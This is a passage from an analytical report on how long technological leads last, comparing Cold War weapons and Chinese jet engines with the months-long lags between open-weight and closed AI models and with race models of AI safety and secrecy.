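| Current airliner engine certified | LEAP-1C, 2016 | CJ-1000A, 2027–28 (expected) | 11–12 |

The 20 years in the third row is a minimum, because it holds only if we assume that the J-20As shown in 2025 had the WS-15 and were ready for service. The lead in stealth fighters as a whole was eight years shorter because China could put a borrowed or older engine in a new airframe.

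Chinese engines compare better on thrust than on service life. The CJ-1000A is meant to produce 13.5 tonnes of thrust, about as much as the LEAP-1C, and to burn 7% less fuel. But service life is the harder test, because designers can often get more thrust by running an engine hotter and accepting a shorter life. The gap in service life was 13 to 1, at 400 hours against 30. No comparable public figures exist for the WS-15, so we can't tell how much of that gap remains.

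The formula for a lead also helps to explain why these gaps are so much longer than the Nene's. The F-22 took about 20 years from the start of the project to service in 2005, so it began in about 1985. If the Chinese project began in 1997, the J-20 took 20 years as well:

12 + 20 − 20 = 12 years

The entire American lead in stealth fighters came from China's later start. This partly supports Gilli and Gilli, since the stolen data and the F-117 wreck did not make China develop one faster than the Americans had. But China was not slower either, despite starting with a much weaker aircraft industry.

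A rival that starts from scratch only once the leader's product is in service will be behind by the full time it takes to build its own. Copying the Nene took the Soviets about 17 months, and building a stealth fighter took China 20 years. Leads last longer when performance depends on process skill built up over years of production and use than when a rival can make a copy from a specimen alone. Chinese engine makers already 3D-print some of their most complicated parts, which may replace some of that skill.

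## How long AI leads have lasted so far

China was more than ten years behind in stealth fighters and airliner engines, but in AI, followers have usually matched the leaders' best public models within a year, and often within a few months. Researchers can measure these leads unusually well because they can give the same tests to every model and the release dates are public.

Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. The strongest open-weight models mostly come from Chinese companies. The leads below are all quality leads, because the followers already have working models of the same general kind.

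### Counting back from a score

To find how far behind a follower is, researchers take its best score on a set of tests and look up when a leading model first reached that score:

**lag = date of measurement − date when a leader first reached the follower's best score**

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag of open-weight models with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, on 1 September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

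The result depends on the day of the count. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, dates the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro to 23 October, but Moonshot published the weights only on 4 November. The same model was behind by:

- 52 days at its launch
- 64 days when the weights came out
- 93 days on 3 December

A lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, so measuring on a release date favours the follower.

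Epoch AI, a research group, avoids this by averaging. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with earlier leaders on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The average lag was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted a follower as level if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to followers, and the lag was six months when Epoch instead required the follower's estimated score to be higher than the leader's.

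Another measure is how long one leading model went unmatched. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* gives OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, a combined score of 95.5. The first open-weight model to come close was DeepSeek V3, with 94.1, in December 2024, so GPT-4o's lead over open-weight models lasted about seven months.

### Government tests and cybersecurity

Lags tend to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model in Epoch's October 2026 results was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162), but warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 had been out for at least a month by October, so its lag at release was shorter than six to seven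 months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, and in July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has since "broadly held", with Moonshot's model matching one that Anthropic released in June.

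AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), finds longer lags in general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, although AISI found it only five months behind on short cybersecurity tasks.

| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag (months) |
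|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka | general | Ergo | 6 |
| Epoch AI | general | best available each day | 4 to 6 |
| CAISI | general | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | general | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| AISI | cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The leader's lead over its nearest rival, usually another company with closed models, is shorter than these figures. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, six weeks after Claude Fable 5.1, and Mantell and Stewart report that the two tied on Epoch's general index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place.

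### o1 and R1

The figures above mix many small improvements. The reasoning model is a better example of a new method. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought to work through a problem before it answers. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did the same. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at its release, the same as the time between those two dates.

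OpenAI revealed that the method behind o1 worked and roughly what it was, but didn't explain how to reproduce it. It said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. It also published graphs showing that o1 became more accurate with more training and with more time to think. It kept the training data and the details of the rewards secret. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the rest.

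Outsiders had to guess how OpenAI had done it. Some suspected it had used a search through many possible lines of reasoning, as in a chess program, or a second model that graded each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported little success with either.

A simpler method worked. DeepSeek described it in a paper that came out with R1:

1. Start with an existing language model, in this case DeepSeek V3.
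2. Give it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.
3. Have it write several answers to each problem.
4. Adjust the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely.

An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned this way without human examples of good reasoning. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek first trained R1 itself on a few thousand worked examples, partly to make its reasoning readable. The company published the weights and the method but not the training data. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

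DeepSeek was probably already working on something similar when o1 appeared, so the 130 days do not measure how long it needed to copy o1. It had published the technique in step 4 in February 2024, seven months before o1, and it showed a preview of R1 on 20 November, only 69 days after OpenAI's preview. OpenAI had also started well before its own release. In November 2023, 14 months before R1, Reuters reported that an internal OpenAI project, then called Q*, could solve school-level mathematics problems, although the early system was probably much weaker than o1. Without the two companies' starting dates, we cannot divide this lead into start delay and build time as we can for the bomb.

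Open-weight models may have come closest to the leaders with R1. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 was released.

### Tuning to the tests

In the same analysis, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Epoch AI also thinks this tuning may make its own estimate too short.

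CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar difference. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI used a well-known public test of software repairs and a private one of its own, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2's score as a share of GPT-5.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 75.3% | 81.0% | 93% |
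| Private | 41.7% | 78.0% | 53% |

GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse on the private test than Opus 4.6, which is older than both of the models Z.ai had named. The two tests require different skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

### Scores and usefulness

A follower's model can match the leader's score without being as useful. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards, but that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like coding. Open-weight models struggled even with those.

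Task length is closer to usefulness than a test score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla, which promotes open software, puts the open-weight lag at about 4.4 months by this measure. It also estimates that the tasks closed models can handle double in length every 5.5 months. At any given moment, the best closed models can therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of:

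2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

If the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can do one that takes about 7 hours. A customer with 2-hour tasks could use either, and the open-weight model would probably be cheaper. But Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which keeps open ones in "perpetual catch-up".

### Models that nobody outside can use

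All these lags start from the day a model became available, or at least known. Companies have working models before then, and Epoch AI notes that they sometimes keep their best ones back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The real lead is:

**real lead = public lag + time the leader kept its model private − time the follower did**

Outsiders usually know only the public lag, which is the time between the two models' releases. If that lag is three months, and the leader tested its model privately for five months and the follower for one, the real lead is 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 months.

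Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but limited access to selected organisations, for finding and repairing flaws in important software. In CAISI's July results it scored 57.2% on a test of building software exploits, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. An index of publicly available models would not have shown this lead.

Mythos Preview's lead in cyber capabilities did not last long. Five months after its announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and had reason to stress the model's danger. GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cybersecurity index, so matching it fully took longer than five months.

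### Theft and distillation

Followers may also have caught up by taking material from the leaders. In the best-documented theft, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working on ventures in China. The files concerned the systems used to train models rather than a finished model, and nobody has shown publicly that they helped a rival catch up.

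Accusations of distillation are more common. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on some of its abilities without anyone stealing a file. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In September, when *Nature* published the R1 paper, DeepSeek said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had trained R1's base model on web pages, some of which contained text from other companies' AI.

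In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Account records can show how much text a company collected, but not how much its models improved as a result. Later that year the American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

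The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's weak results in cybersecurity support the charge of distillation. Raschka estimates that the model was only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out. But Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% on a test of cyberattack skills, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Distillation could produce this pattern, because American models refuse many requests for help with attacks, which leaves a distilled model fewer answers to learn from. However, Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on such tasks, and CAISI warns that its estimate of the model's cybersecurity ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

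## Whether these cases can forecast the lead of an AI inventor

AI followers have mostly been three to eight months behind the leaders, but those lags come from steady improvement of one kind of system. The inventor of a new AI paradigm (a basic way of building AI systems that others then adopt) might stay ahead for much longer or hardly at all. Ord used the history of the atomic bomb to argue that the lead would be short.

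### Ord's argument for early safety work

Ord was answering a proposal that developers should first make AI more powerful and turn to safety just before it reaches strong general intelligence. His argument has four steps:

1. Despite wartime security, key ideas about the bomb reached a rival between two months and two years after each breakthrough.
2. AI developers are unlikely to keep secrets better, so rival teams would be only just behind.
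3. The leader would then have almost no time to spend on safety and control.
4. Research on safety therefore has to go on alongside the research that makes AI more powerful.

The dates of the Soviet spies' reports support the first step. Moscow had a summary of the MAUD report two months after the British committee finished it, and a detailed description of the implosion bomb three months after the first test. News about plutonium took about two years to reach Moscow.

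But these dates reflect one country's spying. Ord accepts this as the main objection, since the Soviet Union had invested heavily in espionage and could recruit from communist societies abroad. He still guesses that spying will remain very effective, and suggests that belief in open technology could lead people to leak secrets, as communism did in the 1940s.

American stealth aircraft are a counterexample. The United States kept its first stealth fighter under extraordinary secrecy for almost ten years before showing it in 1988, according to *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, an American air force officer's thesis (Brow, 2017). The thesis quotes Alan Brown, who worked on the aircraft, as saying that secrecy also serves to "deny an adversary the knowledge that a problem has been solved".

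Ord's second step is weaker, because a rival that has the idea still has to build the device. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 46 months after Fuchs described the American design to it in October 1945, and spent most of that time obtaining uranium and building reactors and chemical plants. A leak leaves the inventor with only a short lead if the rest of the work is quick, as it may be in AI, but not otherwise.

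The third step concerns how much time the leader has, but the leader can use a long lead for safety work only if it knows it has one. The Manhattan Project's scientists hurried because they feared a German bomb. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the German project was nowhere near a working weapon, but nobody on the Allied side knew. In 1949 the Americans did find out that their monopoly had ended, because aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligent AI.

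Ord's conclusion doesn't depend on the lead being short. It is enough that nobody can predict its length. Suppose that the safety work takes 24 months and that the lead is equally likely to last 3 months or 36:

- if the work starts when the lead does, the leader finishes it in time in half the cases
- if it starts 21 months earlier, the leader finishes in time in both

Some safety research can't start that early because researchers have to study the new system itself. The length of the lead still matters for that research.

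### Whether spies need ideas or scale

How much a leak would shorten an AI lead depends on what the leader has that its rivals lack. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the Manhattan Project's spies, ties this question to the scaling hypothesis, the view that making neural networks large enough would eventually produce transformative AI with existing methods. If the hypothesis is true, rivals lack enough hardware and the will to pay for it, so a stolen algorithm would not help them much. If it is false, progress may depend on a few insights that are as easy to pass on as the principle of implosion, and spying would matter far more.

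The essay allows for some exceptions. Building a very large system also takes detailed knowledge of how to choose data and assemble enough computing power, which spies could pass on. They would find it much harder to pass on research taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on, because researchers acquire it over years of working with people who already have it. A rival would probably have to recruit such people instead.

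Scale protects the leader less once the leader has trained a model, because anyone who steals the trained parameters gets the result of all the computing that went into them. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) make a similar point about weapons. Thieves who steal the design of a physical weapon may be unable to build it, but thieves who steal a cyberweapon's code have the weapon itself. The claim about the scaling hypothesis therefore holds for stolen ideas but not for stolen models. The more computing a model took to train, the more a thief saves by copying it. The thief would still need chips to run the model and to train its successor.

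AI companies may also be easier to spy on than the Manhattan Project was. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that they have no equivalent of the government's security clearances and that the penalties for stealing from a company are lower. Spies might act out of nationalism, for money or from a belief in open-source software. But stricter vetting can backfire. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

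### Six influences on an AI lead

The table compares AI with the earlier technologies. The last column gives the likely direction of each effect, since nobody has measured its size.

| Factor | In the earlier cases | In AI | Effect on an AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility information | Stalin ordered a full-scale programme two weeks after Hiroshima | A released model proves that its method works | Shortens it from the day of release |
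| Secrecy | Germany hid its first jet flight, and ten months later American experts still called jets infeasible | A developer can use a model privately, but its staff may leave or talk | Lengthens it for as long as the secret holds |
| Espionage | Spies probably saved the Soviet Union one or two years | A thief may get the finished model as well as the idea | Shortens it, possibly to almost nothing |
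| Industrial scale | The Soviets took four years, mostly to get uranium and build plants | Rivals already own chips that can run many kinds of AI | Lengthens it a little on existing chips, and possibly by years if rivals need new plant |
| Tacit skill | China needed decades to build good fighter engines | Developers learn from experience how to choose data and run large training jobs | Lengthens it until rivals hire the people or learn the skills |
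| Copying from a specimen | Soviet copies of the Nene were in fighters 18 months after the first delivery | Anyone can download an open-weight model, and rivals can distil a closed one from its outputs | Shortens it |

### Existing chips or new plant

Suppose that a rival starts work only when the leader reveals that a new paradigm works. The rival's start delay is then the leader's build time plus however long the leader kept its success private. In the formula for a lead, the leader's build time cancels out:

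**lead = time kept private + rival's build time**

The atomic bomb fits this version well. Three weeks passed between the first American test and Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union then took four years to build its own bomb.

If the new paradigm runs on existing chips, the rival has to work out the method, write the software and train a model. If the idea stayed secret for 3 months after the leader finished, and the rival then needed 5 months for this work, the lead would be 8 months. If the idea leaked 3 months before the leader finished, and the rival started at once, the lead would be 5 − 3 = 2 months. Ord's second step is plausible for this kind of paradigm.

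A paradigm that needed a new type of chip, and new factories to make it, would have more in common with plutonium or turbine blades. If the rival took 36 months to build the plant and train a model, 3 months of privacy would give a lead of 39 months. But a large factory is hard to hide. Suppose that the leader also takes 36 months and that the rival notices the construction and starts 12 months after the leader:

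12 + 36 − 36 = 12 months

The leader's suppliers might also sell the same machines to the rival, as Toshiba did to the Soviet navy's propeller makers.

Some governance researchers want governments to control advanced chips as they control uranium, which could make a lead last longer even without new factories. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear history has no parallel to the release of a trained model, which gives people the result of computing they could not have afforded. Rivals may also find a method that needs fewer chips, as the Soviets needed less uranium once they knew about plutonium.

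### Reasons to expect longer leads

Even if a new method runs on existing chips, a rival may not have enough of them to use it. If the method needs 100 units of computing power, a rival that has 25 units and doubles its stock every year would have to wait two years. But developers also learn to do the same work with less computing. If the requirement halves every year, the rival would have to wait only one year, when it would have 50 units and need 50.

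Chip shortages do not seem to have produced very long leads so far. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China in 2022, as Stafford and colleagues describe, but the best Chinese models have still been less than a year behind on most measures. The lags might have been shorter without the restrictions, however.

Tighter secrecy could also lengthen a lead. A developer that used its best model only inside the company would give rivals no proof that the method works and no outputs to distil. But it would lose the income from selling the model, which it may need to pay for chips. Brow thinks secrecy prolongs an advantage only slightly, because other states work hard to find out what a competitor has. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that secrecy could also stop safety concerns from reaching everyone who needs to hear them.

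AI that speeds up AI research is a more complicated case, because it can widen the gap in ability without lengthening the lead in months. Suppose that a new system lets its inventor do research four times as fast, and that a rival builds a similar system six months later. By then the leader has done:

4 × 6 = 24 months of research at the old speed

The rival now also works four times as fast, so it stays six months behind. The lead in months would grow only if the leader used its advantage to slow the rival down, for instance by buying up chips. The leader might shrink its own lead by selling access to the system, which would speed up the rival's research.

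If the new AI sped up research, a six-month lead might be long enough for two years' worth of safety research, which could answer Ord's worry about time. But the developers would have to rely on the AI to help make itself safe before they had finished checking whether they could trust it. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time or computing, so safety research might not speed up as much as other research.

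### Problems with the comparison

Bostrom's six gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union are too few to support a reliable forecast. Their median is 20 months, although none of the six was between 4 and 36 months. If we define the fusion bomb so that the earlier Soviet date counts, the median drops to 6.5 months, about a third as long.

Brow's survey of early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth adds a much longer lead. The American advantage in stealth lasted almost twenty years, from the mid-1980s to about 2002. In Brow's account, China and Russia ended it by developing ways to keep American forces at a distance, so a rival can end an advantage without copying the device. But the Soviet Union, the rival that stealth was meant to beat, collapsed during those years. Brow's answer to how long an advantage lasts is "it depends". He ranks four influences, putting the political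 situation and the way armed forces use a technology above industry and secrecy. With only three cases, many other rankings would fit equally well. He also expects industry to matter less for cyberweapons, which need far fewer people and resources than physical weapons.

The cases are also famous, which makes them unrepresentative. Historians have written much more about the atomic bomb than about inventions that rivals copied within weeks or that nobody else wanted. Leaving out the quickly copied inventions makes leads look longer than they usually are, while leaving out the unwanted ones makes leads look shorter, and we can't tell which effect is larger.

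Martin and Halina object that the Manhattan Project was unusual even among large research projects. The basic science was settled before it began, the goal was clear, refugees from Europe had brought exceptional talent to the United States, the government spent about $30 billion in today's money, and everyone feared Hitler. They find none of these conditions in AI. Their point about money is out of date, since several technology companies now each spend more than $30 billion a year on AI infrastructure.

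The difference in the science may matter more for the length of a lead. Physicists in every major country read about fission in 1939 and could see what to aim for. If nobody understands the principles of a new AI paradigm beforehand, rivals may not be working on it when the inventor succeeds, and they would start long after the inventor did. Nobody who saw the first atomic test could doubt that the bomb worked, but researchers may disagree about whether an AI inventor has succeeded.

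Another objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry. Martin and Halina prefer to compare it with the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and whose effects spread gradually. The Modern War Institute article cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries take years or decades to absorb such technologies, and that absorbing them often matters more than inventing them. Ding's argument is a good reason to doubt that the inventor of a new paradigm would quickly become much richer or more powerful than its rivals. It matters less for safety work, because a rival's new model can make the leader hurry long before most businesses have learned to use that model.

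Hatz replies to critics of the nuclear comparison in her review of 43 works. She accepts that AI is mostly software, that it advances faster, that private companies lead it and that nothing like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. But she finds that many authors use the comparison in ways that do not require the two technologies to be very similar:

- They borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe competition between states.
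- They learn from failures, as Ord does from the spying at Los Alamos.
- They use old proposals for international control to make equally ambitious ones for AI seem worth discussing.

This is a good defence of studying the bomb, but none of these uses is a forecast. Predicting a four-year AI lead from the four-year atomic monopoly would require AI and the bomb to be closely similar, which Hatz says the other uses don't need. Her selection of works also favours the comparison, because she included only those that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI.

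### Whether a close race is more dangerous

Even if we could forecast how long a lead would last, theorists disagree about whether a longer lead would make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. This suggests that a close race is dangerous, but it doesn't show whether the leader or the follower is more likely to take the risk.

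*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and winning that the leader of an AI race faces. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team would hate to see another succeed. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

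When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses:

**safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

At this level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. The results for three cases are:

- gap of 0.2, enmity of 1: safety of 0.2, so an 80% chance of disaster
- gap of 0.6, enmity of 1: safety of 0.6, so a 40% chance
- gap of 0.2, enmity of 0.4: safety of 0.5, so a 50% chance

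A larger lead therefore makes the leader more careful. More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster, because the best two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more developers also shifts resources towards speed.

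Information about capabilities also raises the danger. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the average chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50%. These percentages depend on the model's arbitrary units, but they show how spying could increase the risk even if a rival learned nothing from it about how to build AI.

In a model by Stafford and colleagues, two states learn more about a technology as time passes, and the one that is behind may catch up. Either the leader or the follower can wait, deploy a safer version that is less likely to win, or gamble on a riskier one. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is only a little behind has the most reason to take a short cut, because two runners who are level can each hope to win fairly and one who is far behind gives up.

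In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on the follower. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids risky technology unless it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. A capable and very hostile follower will use risky technology while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

The two models give different results mainly because Armstrong and colleagues fix the teams' capabilities from the start. In their model, the most capable team always wins, so the danger comes from the precautions it gives up to stay in front. In the other model, a follower can deploy first, and it may also choose to wait if it has a fair chance of catching up. More enmity never makes a race safer in either model. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* therefore concludes that spying probably increases the risk overall, since it makes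 rivals more hostile even where a closer race would be safer.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little experimental evidence about how people behave when they are behind. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied.

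The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, but found no difference. In a later, exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice rose by more than 80% after the opponent had made one. Players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, but only when both players had chosen safely in the previous round. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In the game, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone.

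In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies would do this voluntarily. In its model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, which is slower than the fastest a company can develop AI. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company has gone beyond what safety research can handle. If this risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader races to a certain point and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last.

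Even if the leader pauses, its lead may be too short for safety research to catch up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rival and six months beyond what safety research can handle, and safety research moves at half the speed of AI development. Safety research would need 12 months to catch up, but the rival would need only six. By then, safety research would have closed only half the gap.

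Fudenberg and Koh also find that the companies are less likely to hold back if they can hide new abilities until they deploy them, because a company that breaks the pause can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy could therefore lengthen an AI lead and also make the companies less likely to slow down for safety.
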